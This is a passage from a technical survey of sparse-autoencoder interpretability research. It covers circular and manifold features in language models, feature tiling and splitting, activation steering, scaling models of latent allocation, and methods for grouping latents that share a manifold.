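The next step is simpler to describe with curves than with latents. To notice that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which has its own curve on the line-break tokens. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve until it lines up with the other at a small offset, so a head responds most strongly when the count is slightly below the width. Described with latents, the same operation is a table of interactions between count latents and width latents. With ten latents for the count and ten for the width (the second number is invented),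 the table has 100 entries. The paper calls this extra burden a "complexity tax".

### Do models compute with the circle?

Engels and colleagues had earlier asked whether models compute with the circles of days and months. They found the circles by grouping latents in dictionaries for Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-2, then tested models on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right despite its circles, so a circle in the activations does not mean the model can do arithmetic with it.

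For Llama and Mistral, they then changed the day inside the model. The procedure had four steps.

1. Reduce the activations on the day token to the five directions along which they vary most.
2. Fit a linear map from those five numbers to a circle, with the seven days evenly spaced on it.
3. Replace the prompt's point on the circle with the point for another day.
4. Set everything outside the circle to its average over all prompts.

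They measured the effect as a difference in logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually had more effect than replacing all five directions and leaving the rest unchanged. That comparison slightly favors the circle, because only the circle test averaged out the rest of the vector, where the model might keep a second copy of the day.

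A plane taken from a dictionary worked nearly as well in Mistral's layer 8. Its circle shifted the logit difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations (more negative means a stronger push toward the new day). When both circles were carried over to layer 6, the dictionary's still reached −2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect (0.03). Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that the dictionary found something closer to the model's true features. The experiment moved the whole group of latents together, so it is weak evidence about what any one latent does.

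### A ring or seven spokes?

All of these experiments used only the seven days. A ring also contains the points between the days, and researchers disagree about whether these represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday, as expected if the ring represented continuous time.

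Gupta and colleagues tested this more thoroughly and reached a different conclusion. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days and measured how far each time moved the activation around the ring in Llama 3.1 8B. The shifts went in the expected direction but were at most 6.3°, whereas neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the activation about as much. Moving the activation part of the way toward the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it equally far in the separate clock-time direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

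They also measured how much small changes at different points of the ring affect later layers. At layer 2, changes near a day had little effect, while changes between two days had much more. The insensitive regions extended inward and outward from each day like the spokes of a wheel. Part of this pattern comes from the model's tendency to predict the names of days, but a weaker version remained after they removed those words from the output.

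The same gaps appeared in natural text. Activations from 49,678 short excerpts, each ending in the name of a day, formed seven clusters with little between them. The preceding words moved all seven clusters together but did not rotate them around the ring.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had reported smooth transitions in the same model. When they moved along a curve fitted through the average activations for the days, the model's answer changed gradually from one day to the next. Distances along this curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's output distributions. But they worked at layer 28 of 32, with questions whose answer is a day. Gupta and colleagues, who also saw smoother changes there, expect layers this late to represent the model's output, and an output that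 is half Tuesday and half Wednesday is a mixture of two answers.

The weekday results are weak evidence for tiling because the activations may occupy seven spokes, each an ordinary feature with one direction and a varying strength. In that case, a dictionary with one latent per day would have found the true features, even though a plot of its latents would look like a circle broken into pieces. The character counts are a better test because ten latents cover 150 values, and the text has no natural boundaries where one latent gives way to the next.

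### Why real dictionaries tile when planted shells did not

In the planted tests, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders stopped adding latents at about two per embedding dimension once the distance from the origin varied. The distance also varies in real models. Engels and colleagues found that the main direction of variation in their groups of latents was an "intensity" that determines the radius of the circle. But the intensity has a direction of its own, so the shape resembles a cone. The calculation below shows how much this matters, but none of these studies tested its conclusions.

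Write a day at angle $\theta$ and intensity $r$ as

$$r\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ 1)$$

The third coordinate is shared by all days and means roughly "this is a day of the week". A latent with encoder weights $(\cos\phi,\ \sin\phi,\ -0.7)$ and zero bias then has the score

$$r\,\big(\cos(\theta-\phi) - 0.7\big)$$

This is positive only within 46° of $\phi$, at every intensity. The days are about 51° apart, so the latent fires for one day only. On the planted shell, a latent with zero bias always fired on half of the circle. Here the latent can fire on a narrower arc without a fixed threshold, because it can subtract the shared coordinate. The proof that extra latents cannot help on a shell doesn't apply to a cone, because it requires every point to have an opposite point in the data, and no point on a cone has one.

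Tiling also lowers the L1 penalty on a cone. Three latents can reconstruct the whole cone exactly if their directions are proportional to $(2\cos\phi,\ 2\sin\phi,\ 1)$ at $\phi = 0°$, 120° and 240°. They would satisfy the strict definition of capture, which is impossible for a centered shape. But their activations sum to $2.24\,r$. With seven latents, each pointing at one day, the sum is $1.41\,r$, which is 37% less, and only one latent is active at a time. Both the L1 penalty and a tight sparsity budget therefore favor seven latents over three.

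The argument does not depend on the days forming seven clusters. If they filled the cone at every angle, many overlapping latents of this kind could still rebuild it almost exactly, with a total of about $1.46\,r$.

However, the evidence for the cone depends on the dictionary, because the method groups latents with similar decoder directions, and sums of similar directions automatically share a common component. Planting a cone with varying intensity would be a cleaner test.

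The ripples probably matter too for the character counts. A signed basis for a six-dimensional space needs 12 latents, with about six active at a time. The crosscoder uses ten latents, with two or three active, so in this case tiling needs fewer latents in total and fewer active at once. By the earlier calculation, TopK autoencoders that allow only a few active latents could tile even the planted shell.

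### Labels

Like the temperature labels Goodfire describes, a label such as "years ending in 7" would be accurate for a last-digit latent but would not show that the model arranges years along a curve.

Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. They saw dozens of latents related to line breaks, but could not tell how they differed by reading the texts that activated them. The roles became clear only after they ran the latents on the synthetic text, where the count was known.

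A label can also hide differences between latents. Three of the latents in the study are active at roughly 20 to 45 characters into a line. One responds at every line width, one responds more strongly on wide lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of the line. The label "about 30 characters into the line" would fit all three. None of these studies measures how often this happens, so it is unclear how common the problem is in a dictionary with millions of latents.

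### Steering with one latent

Steering a model means changing its activations while it runs in order to change its behavior. Researchers often do this by adding a multiple of one dictionary latent's decoder direction. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this works poorly when the latent covers one patch of a curved manifold, because adding its direction moves the activation off the manifold instead of along it.

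Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle and a dictionary has one latent for each day. If the activation is at Monday and we add Thursday's direction at equal strength, the result is a weak signal for the wrong days. Thursday is 154° from Monday, so the sum points at 77°, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, and its length is only 0.45 of the circle's radius. If we also set the Monday latent to zero, the activation lands exactly on Thursday. The failure in this example comes from changing one latent while leaving the others alone, and it is easy to correct because each day has its own latent.

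The direct evidence concerns steering along straight lines between averages, a related but different intervention. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, along either a fitted curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the probability passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbors, and in some of their tasks unrelated words became more likely than any correct option near the midpoint. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares the same two methods on a task where the model's output should follow a distribution with a given mean. Straight-line steering pushed the predictions away from the intended family of distributions, while steering along the manifold kept them much closer to it.

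The straight line and the curve end at the same activation, so the choice between them matters only if you want to stop partway. Leaving the manifold is also not always harmful. When Engels and colleagues placed Mistral's activation at many points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding of spokes along which the model is insensitive to movement. Increasing a day's own latent moves the activation outward along its spoke, and the model seems to tolerate that change.

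### Different dictionaries, similar coordinates

Dictionaries trained separately on the same circle can place their latents at different points. To see whether dictionaries for Llama also differ, Bhalla and colleagues compared their autoencoders using optimal transport, which finds the best way to match one set of points to another. They found that decoder directions matched poorly, activations on random text matched slightly better, and activations on the texts for one concept matched well. They conclude that dictionaries capture the same geometry for a concept even when their individual latents differ.

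This supports the view that the manifold is more stable than its tiles. However, the autoencoders differed in architecture, width and sparsity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random starting weights. Some agreement is also unavoidable, because any two autoencoders that reconstruct the same temperature prompts accurately must have activations that change with temperature.

The character counts behaved differently. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each, with the same gradual widening. The larger dictionaries did not cut the curve into ever finer pieces, apart from the extra latents that respond to line width. They suggest that the start of the line fixes the pattern, since the first latent has to begin at zero and the others follow, whereas a circle has no such starting point. If this is right, individual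 latents should be stable whenever the data has ends or clusters, and the seven clusters of days would fix them just as well.

### The case for narrow latents

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku through latents with a limited range, so these results do not show that such latents are a poor description. They had first tried to find the mechanism by fitting probes, simple models trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They learned from the latents that the model keeps the character count and the line width separate, and where in the text it stores each one.

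The geometric description also takes more work to produce, because it requires a variable that the researcher can already name and measure, such as a count or a date. Gurnee and colleagues expect the approach to become difficult for concepts without an obvious scale, and they relied on latents alone for the parts of the mechanism that involve the meaning of the next word. If nobody knows how to order the values of a concept, a set of labeled latents may be the only description available.

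Bhalla and colleagues object mainly to dilution and much less to shattering. A researcher can still learn a shattered variable by collecting its regions. The ten character-count latents are close to shattering, since they follow a regular order and two or three are active at a time. The Llama autoencoders look more diluted, at least on average over all nine concepts. Separate results for each concept would show whether dilution affects all of them or mainly those, such as geography and color, whose shapes have more than one dimension.

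## How many features does a dictionary contain if some of them are manifolds?

A dictionary can use many latents to represent one variable, as with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its width is not the number of features it contains. The gap between the two numbers depends on how latents are divided between common manifolds and rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath modeled this division and found that, under some conditions, most latents in a wide dictionary would represent features that a narrower one already represents. Their estimates of whether real dictionaries meet those conditions are rough, and one contains an error that changes the answer.

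### Feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of several widths on the same 512-neuron layer of a small language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

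Of the three base64 latents, one fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the last on strings that decode to ordinary text. The model uses the distinction between letters and digits, because a lone digit is unlikely to be followed by another when two digits in a row would normally form a single token. Other splits are harder to justify, such as the over one hundred latents in one of the wider dictionaries that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

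Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has an idealized set of true features, many of them in tight clusters. If so, a small dictionary gives each cluster one latent, a larger one separates the members, and the splitting stops when every true feature has its own latent. But they also said that some features might be manifolds, which may have no unique description as a finite list of one-dimensional features. The splitting then need not stop, which they suggested might explain why they kept seeing more of it. They added that finding the "correct number of features" might in that case not be a well-posed problem.

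Splitting can also distort a count when the features are ordinary directions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that form a hierarchy, such as mathematics with algebra and geometry below it, and found that sparse autoencoders do not split them robustly. A general latent stops firing on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent has taken them over, which they call absorption. For example, a latent for mathematics might stop firing on algebra, so its firing rate would understate how common mathematics is.

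### The allocation model

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath adapted their model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). Brill asked how a network should divide a limited number of adjustable parts among data clusters of very different sizes. In the adapted model, the parts are latents and the clusters are features.

The model rests on three assumptions. Each latent fires for only one feature, its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are at right angles. The squared error and the sparsity penalty then both split into a separate term for each feature. If feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs and has $n_i$ latents, the average loss is

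$$\sum_i p_i\,L(n_i), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $N$ is the width of the dictionary and $L(n)$ is the loss on one feature that has $n$ latents. Superposition breaks the assumption about right angles, and dictionaries that share latents between manifolds break the one about separate latents, so the model is an idealization.

It also assumes two power laws. If we number the features from the most to the least common,

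$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the 100th feature is 1,000 times rarer than the first. When $\beta$ is small, the loss on a manifold falls slowly as latents are added and keeps falling even after many have been added.

In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the loss, so the last latent on every feature must save the same amount $\mu$. The saving is the slope of $L$ multiplied by $p_i$:

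$$\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

For instance, a feature that is four times as common as another gets twice as many latents if $\beta = 1$ and nearly four times as many if $\beta$ is close to zero.

Latents run out at some rank $D$, where a feature gets about one latent and all rarer features get none. $D$ is therefore the number of features found. Feature $i$ has $(D/i)^\gamma$ latents, and adding these up gives

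$$N = D^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

The outcome depends on whether this sum keeps growing.

If $\alpha < \beta$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum grows roughly as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. The powers of $D$ combine to give

$$D \approx (1-\gamma)\,N = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1+\beta}\,N$$

The dictionary uses a fixed share of its latents to find new features, whatever its width. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, it finds one feature for every two latents.

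If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant $Z$ however many terms it has. Then $N = Z D^\gamma$, and

$$D \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

The number of features grows more slowly than the number of latents, so the share of latents that learn a new feature shrinks toward zero. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call this regime pathological. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, and a dictionary with 100 times more latents learns only $100^{0.7} \approx 25$ times more features. The constant $Z$ is about 2.9 here, so the most common feature takes up about a third of all latents at every width.

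They also simulated the pathological regime, where a dictionary with 100 million latents found only about 3 million features, or 33 latents per feature on average. This figure also depends on how much the first latent on a feature reduces the loss, which the two power-law exponents don't determine. Brill's approximation for the cutoff rank would give only about 220,000 features at that width for the worked example above.

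The loss of the whole dictionary falls as $N^{-\min(\alpha,\beta)}$ in both regimes, so measuring it does not distinguish them. That requires estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately.

### Estimating α

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath estimated $\alpha$ from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 language models. They ranked the latents of two dictionaries by how often they fire, plotted firing frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, and measured the slope between the 100th and 10,000th latents. The slope was −0.74 for the dictionary with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000. They concluded that $\alpha$ would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

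That does not follow from their definition, in which the frequencies fall like $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The slope is then $-(1+\alpha)$, so slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 mean that $\alpha$ is about −0.26 and −0.43. Both values are below any positive $\beta$, so both dictionaries are in the benign regime. With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula for $D$ gives about 30 features per 100 latents for the narrower dictionary and 46 for the wider one.

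The corrected values are not good estimates either. The sum of the $p_i$ is the average number of features present on an input, so it must be finite, but frequencies that fall this slowly would have an infinite sum over an unlimited list of features. The true curve must therefore get steeper somewhere, and the regime depends on that steeper part, which a dictionary with 32,000 latents may not reach. The two slopes also differ, although both dictionaries describe the same family of models and the frequencies of the true features cannot depend on dictionary width.

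Michaud, Gorton and McGrath list several reasons why the firing rates of latents may not match the frequencies of features, including absorption and tiling. They did not calculate how much tiling distorts the rates, but this follows from the model. If one latent at a time fires on a tiled manifold, each latent fires on a share $p_i/n_i$ of inputs. In the best allocation, this share is proportional to $p_i^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$, which hardly varies when $\beta$ is small. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, all the latents in a dictionary of 32,000 would fire at rates within a factor of two of one another, and about 11,000 would belong to a single feature. The measured rates fall by a factor of 14 to 30 between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, which is some evidence against the extreme case in which every feature is a manifold that takes up latents this easily.

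Another way to estimate $\alpha$, which they call highly speculative, uses the scaling laws of language models. If the features are skills that a network learns one by one as it grows, the rate at which its error falls with size should depend on how quickly the frequencies of those skills fall. The published exponents are 0.07 and 0.34. Brill's theory gives $\alpha = 1$ for high-dimensional data at a critical point between many separate clusters and one dominant cluster. These values all concern what a network learns from its data, and no one has shown that the features in one layer's activations follow the same distribution.

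### Estimating β

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath set $\beta$ to about 0.05, the value they had measured on hollow spheres. This is the slope of the total loss, part of which does not depend on the number of latents, but the allocation depends only on how much the next latent reduces the loss. The corrections that follow are calculations, not experimental results.

With an L1 weight of 0.1, a point at distance 1 from the origin has a loss of at least 0.0975 with any dictionary. A latent that points straight at it reaches this minimum with an activation of 0.95, which leaves a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095. If the loss at 100 latents is 0.21, about what a signed basis gives on a sphere in eight dimensions, a slope of −0.05 brings it down to 0.167 at 10,000 latents. The part of the loss above the minimum falls from 0.113 to 0.069, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1,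 twice the published value.

The exponent should rise further in very wide dictionaries. With ideal tiling, the loss above the floor is proportional to the square of the spacing between latents. On a manifold with intrinsic dimension $m$, the spacing shrinks as $n^{-1/m}$, so the exponent is $2/m$. That gives 2 for a circle ($m = 1$) and 0.29 for a sphere in eight dimensions ($m = 7$).

The next table shows how many times more features a wide dictionary finds with 100 times more latents, if all features have the same $\beta$.

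| α | β = 0.05 (total loss) | β = 0.1 (floor removed) | β = 0.29 (ideal tiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative (Gemma Scope slopes) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.07 (language model scaling) | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.34 (language model scaling) | 37 | 44 | 84 |
| 0.5 (worked example) | 25 | 29 | 53 |
| 1 (Brill's critical point) | 11 | 13 | 20 |

Removing the floor from the loss matters most for manifolds that stop absorbing latents, such as the shells of varying radius. On the plateau, the total loss has zero slope, and putting $\beta = 0$ into the formula gives the slowest growth in features for any given $\alpha$. But a flat curve means that another latent on that manifold would not reduce the loss, so all further latents should go to new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat the plateau as reassuring, although their formula, applied to the total loss, would imply the opposite.

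Dictionaries for real models have a floor too. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders on activations of GPT-4 and fitted the loss as

$$0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the training compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used. At $C = 0.00001$ the loss is about 0.24, and its overall slope there is only −0.05, although the part above the floor has an exponent of 0.084. These figures concern a whole dictionary and compute instead of width, so they are not an estimate of $\beta$ for a single feature.

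The exponent for width also varies between layers of the same model. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders from 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Four measures of the geometry of each layer's activations predicted the differences, and the relationship fitted on one model also predicted the exponents of the other. In layers with autoencoders of enough different widths to estimate a loss floor, the floor was higher where the activations were more curved and had more intrinsic dimensions. One pair of exponents is therefore unlikely to describe even a single model.

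### If only some features are manifolds

In the model, every feature has the same loss curve, but a language model probably has many ordinary directions alongside its manifolds. An ordinary direction needs one latent, which lowers its loss by about 0.9, from 1 to the floor of about 0.1. By the estimates above, adding a latent to a sphere in eight dimensions that already has 1,000 lowers its loss by about 0.00001. A latent for a new ordinary feature should therefore reduce the total loss more than another latent on the sphere, unless the new feature is nearly 100,000 times rarer than the sphere. Under the published power law, that threshold falls to about 1,400 times rarer.

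This can change the count several times over. As an invented example, suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$, every hundredth feature is a hollow sphere in eight dimensions, and the others are ordinary directions. A dictionary with 34 million latents, the width of a large one that Anthropic trained, finds about 7 million features under the power law with $\beta = 0.05$ and about 30 million if we use the estimated savings instead. The exponents put both calculations in the pathological regime, but that regime describes the limit of very wide dictionaries, and in the second calculation tiling takes over only at widths far beyond any that researchers have trained.

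The feature count depends on extrapolating the sphere's loss curve from 10,000 latents to several hundred thousand. If the curve gets steeper, as ideal tiling implies, the spheres take fewer latents and the count is a little higher. The count is lower if more of the features are hollow manifolds.

### Looking for crowded latents

Tiling should be detectable from the decoder directions, because latents that cover neighboring patches of a manifold point in similar directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath looked for it by finding each latent's nearest neighbor in cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

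In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2 model, neighboring latents were closer together than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath checked this group in a dictionary with 262,000 latents and found that every latent's nearest neighbor was dead, meaning it had not fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or single letters. The researchers have no explanation, but they wonder whether the autoencoder had started to tile a manifold there and then switched off latents that had come too close together.

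They found more crowding in an image-recognition network, InceptionV1, where they trained a ReLU autoencoder with 7,680 latents and an L1 penalty. A meaningful fraction of its latents had a very close neighbor. These latents could be tiling a manifold or duplicating each other. The L1 penalty does little to prevent duplicates, since two identical latents with half the activation each incur the same penalty as one.

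A test for high similarity can also miss manifolds. On a circle, neighboring latents reach a similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them, no more than 14° apart. On a sphere in eight dimensions, 10,000 evenly spread latents would have neighbors about 34° apart, with a similarity of about 0.82. If the latents were scattered at random, the typical similarity between neighbors would be about 0.94. A threshold of 0.97 would therefore miss the manifolds that can absorb the most latents, even if they had absorbed thousands.

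The clusters of discrete features that Bricken and colleagues proposed would also produce moderately close neighbors, so such neighbors do not prove tiling. A latent for "the" in mathematics and one for "the" in physics may point in similar directions because similar words follow both. To identify tiling, one would have to check whether the latents in a cluster respond to neighboring values of some variable, which decoder directions alone can't show.

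### Counting a manifold once

Suppose that a model has ten ordinary features and one circle. A dictionary uses 34 latents if it tiles the circle with 24 of them, and 14 if it learns a signed basis of four for the circle. Counting dimensions gives 12, because the circle spans two. Under the rule of Engels and colleagues, a feature that cannot be split counts as one, which gives 11. Counting the planted shapes also gives 11 here, but the two methods can disagree, because the rule splits a circle with Gaussian radial variation into two features.

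Description length might let us count features without first deciding what a feature is. In a note from May 2023, Anthropic proposed defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations. A factorization consists of a dictionary and a list of latent activations for every input, and its total information is the number of bits needed to write down both. A wider dictionary takes more bits, but it can make the latent activations sparser, so that they take fewer.

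To test this, the Anthropic researchers planted sparse combinations of directions in a 32-dimensional space and ran dictionary learning with various widths and penalties. Dictionaries with as many directions as were planted recovered those directions best and gave the best trade-off between reconstruction error and total information. Plots of error against information "bounced" at that width. The researchers thought that a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist.

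All of the planted features in that test were single directions. A calculation suggests that the method would not count a circle as one feature. Suppose the circle is always present and we want to record the position on it to within about 10°. A tiled dictionary of 24 latents, with one active at a time, needs about 6 bits per input to record which latents are on, if we encode each latent separately. A signed basis needs about 8 bits, because two activations are nonzero and we must record the strength of each. The tiled dictionary has 20 extra directions, which we must write down once. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, at 4 bits per number, they take about 330,000 bits. The tiled dictionary saves that many bits after roughly 180,000 inputs, and researchers train dictionaries on billions.

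The advantage disappears if the encoding groups a circle's latents, because recording a single angle to one part in 24 takes 4.6 bits and the dictionary then needs only two directions for the circle. A researcher can therefore use description length to count a manifold once, but only by allowing for groups beforehand, as in dictionaries built from blocks.

### Is there a true number of features?

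A question underlying these methods is whether a language model has a definite number of features. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith argued that interpretability researchers often assume it does without saying so. Smith worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Smith accepts that networks represent some things as linear directions, but doubts the stronger claim that everything a network represents has its own direction and that each direction stands for one understandable concept. If this claim were true, a large enough list of features would describe the whole model, and it would make sense to ask how many are missing. Anthropic's researchers had speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features than they had found with a dictionary of 34 million latents.

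One of Smith's objections is that concepts do not come in natural units. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of many breeds. Another is that a wider dictionary does not necessarily bring us closer to the truth. Suppose a model represents colored shapes with three directions for color and three for shape. A dictionary with enough latents could learn one for each combination, such as "red square", and so have nine latents for six features. In the limit, it could have one latent for every data point, which would explain nothing. The same problem arises when latents tile a continuous variable, except that a circle has no equivalent of the six original directions to recover.

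Smith's deeper objection is that a model can contain knowledge that it doesn't represent as a feature. A chess program may always move its knights correctly because of how its many parts work together, although no single part encodes the rule. Any count of features would leave out such knowledge, however the researcher treated manifolds.

Some readers asked whether the hypothesis could be tested, and one commenter doubted that current methods could distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot understand. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that does not fit the model of independent directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, and gave the circular features of Engels and colleagues as an example. Defenders could rescue the hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature, which Smith called a common move.

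Allowing features with several dimensions loosens the definition of a feature, but a count of features can still be right or wrong. In the experiment that planted 48 manifolds, the correct count was 48, and a method that returned 300 would have been wrong. The harder problem is that nobody knows which counting rule gives the right answer in a network whose features were not planted.

Smith also expected a stronger version of the hypothesis to predict a change in the scaling curves once a dictionary is wide enough to hold all the true features, and knew of no evidence for such a change, even in toy models. Anthropic's bounce looks like evidence of that kind, but it came from a classical dictionary-learning algorithm, not a sparse autoencoder, and from data constructed to have a true number of features.

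Bricken and colleagues, however, found that features recur in separately trained models. They compared dictionaries for two small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and matched each latent with the most similar one from the other model. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. This suggests that the dictionaries pick up something real, but it doesn't determine how many features there are, because two models could share a manifold that their dictionaries divide into similar pieces.

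The essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* argues that the true features should be a property of the model's weights, recognizable without the full dataset. The number of features would then not depend on the width of a dictionary or on how often a variable takes each value. The toy models of superposition meet this standard, but the essay leaves open whether the features in sparse autoencoders do. Applying the standard to the days of the week would require knowing whether later layers treat the ring as one variable or as seven states, which experiments on activations have not yet settled.

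In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith also described how researchers have moved away from the idea that a dictionary lists a model's true variables, and toward using sparse autoencoders as approximate tools for exploration. Researchers who use a dictionary for exploration can work with ten latents for a character count without deciding whether they are ten features or one.

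## Can the latents that share a manifold be found and regrouped?

Ten latents that represent a character count can be treated as one variable only if someone knows they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues knew because they could set the count themselves. For most variables, nobody knows in advance what to vary, so a researcher has to find the groups in the dictionary itself. Two obvious clues are the direction a latent points in, which Engels and colleagues used, and the inputs it fires on, which Bhalla and colleagues used.

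### Grouping by direction

Engels and colleagues expected a large dictionary to cover a circle with many latents. Neighboring latents on a circle point in similar directions. Their method has four steps.

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions.
2. Group the latents. In the simplest version, link any two whose similarity is above a threshold. A cluster is then a set of latents connected by links, either directly or through other latents.
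3. Take one cluster, run the activations through the autoencoder, set all latents outside the cluster to zero and decode. Skip inputs on which no latent in the cluster fires.
4. Run a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the decoded points. Look for circles and other shapes by eye, or score the points automatically.

The scores are the separability index and the mixture index, which soften the two conditions in the definition of an irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues computed both in the planes spanned by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5 of each cluster, then averaged the results. To estimate mutual information for the separability index, they divided a square around the cloud into 40 × 40 cells and compared the share of points in each cell with the share expected if the two coordinates were independent. For the mixture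 index they set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. Even a perfect circle scores about 0.22 on this index, by a hand calculation, and seven evenly spaced points score 0.29. They ranked clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index.

In GPT-2, the researchers divided roughly 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and looked at about 500. Three were clear circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. The automatic ranking put these three 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. These ranks are encouraging because the ranking averages over four planes, and the circles usually show up in only one, the plane of components 2 and 3. But when the researchers combined the two scores differently, the months fell from 28th to 105th.

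The Mistral 7B dictionary has 65,536 latents, too many for the same clustering algorithm to be practical. Instead, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbors and dropped links with a similarity below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents, and they inspected about 2,000 of those clusters. They found the days and months again, with a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday and with seasons among the months. They found no other clearly irreducible features.

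Inspecting about 2,500 clusters therefore yielded five circles. Engels and colleagues don't know why there were so few. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, the clustering may be too weak, most such features may have more than two dimensions, or there may not be many.

### When similar directions are enough

Bhalla and colleagues object that latents' directions are a poor guide to which latents share a manifold, because latents that capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular and latents that tile it need not point in similar directions either. Yet clustering by direction recovered both planted circles and the days of the week, and a short calculation suggests why.

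On a circle with $n$ evenly spaced latents, neighbors have a cosine similarity of $\cos(360°/n)$. With six or more latents this is at least 0.5, so links connect the whole circle and put even opposite latents in one cluster. With four latents, neighbors are at right angles and their similarity is zero, so the method returns four separate clusters. The planted circles were an easy case because they lay in perpendicular planes, so no link could join one circle to another.

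The latents for the days of the week are easy to regroup for a similar reason. If seven latents are evenly spaced on a flat ring, neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.62. If the days also share an intensity direction, as on a cone, this rises to 0.81. Two random directions in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

A segment centered at the origin is the worst case for clustering by direction. Its two latents point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1, and no other latents lie between them to link them. If the temperature line passed through the origin, this clustering would never join "cold" and "hot".

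Clustering can find a group of latents with low average similarity, because it only needs each latent to have a close neighbor. It would find a circle with 24 latents, for example, even though their median similarity is about zero. Related latents can therefore look unrelated by this measure. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares 22 latents, each chosen as the best detector of a one- or two-letter prefix beginning with "a". Their median similarity is 0.14 in a dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072.

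Engels and colleagues suggested scoring each pair of latents by its cosine similarity or its Jaccard similarity, whichever is larger. The Jaccard similarity is the number of inputs on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Using the larger score would help with a captured circle, but the threshold would also have to be lower than the 0.5 they used for Mistral, because two latents that each fire on half the circle, 90° apart, have a Jaccard similarity of 1/3.

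### Tests by other groups

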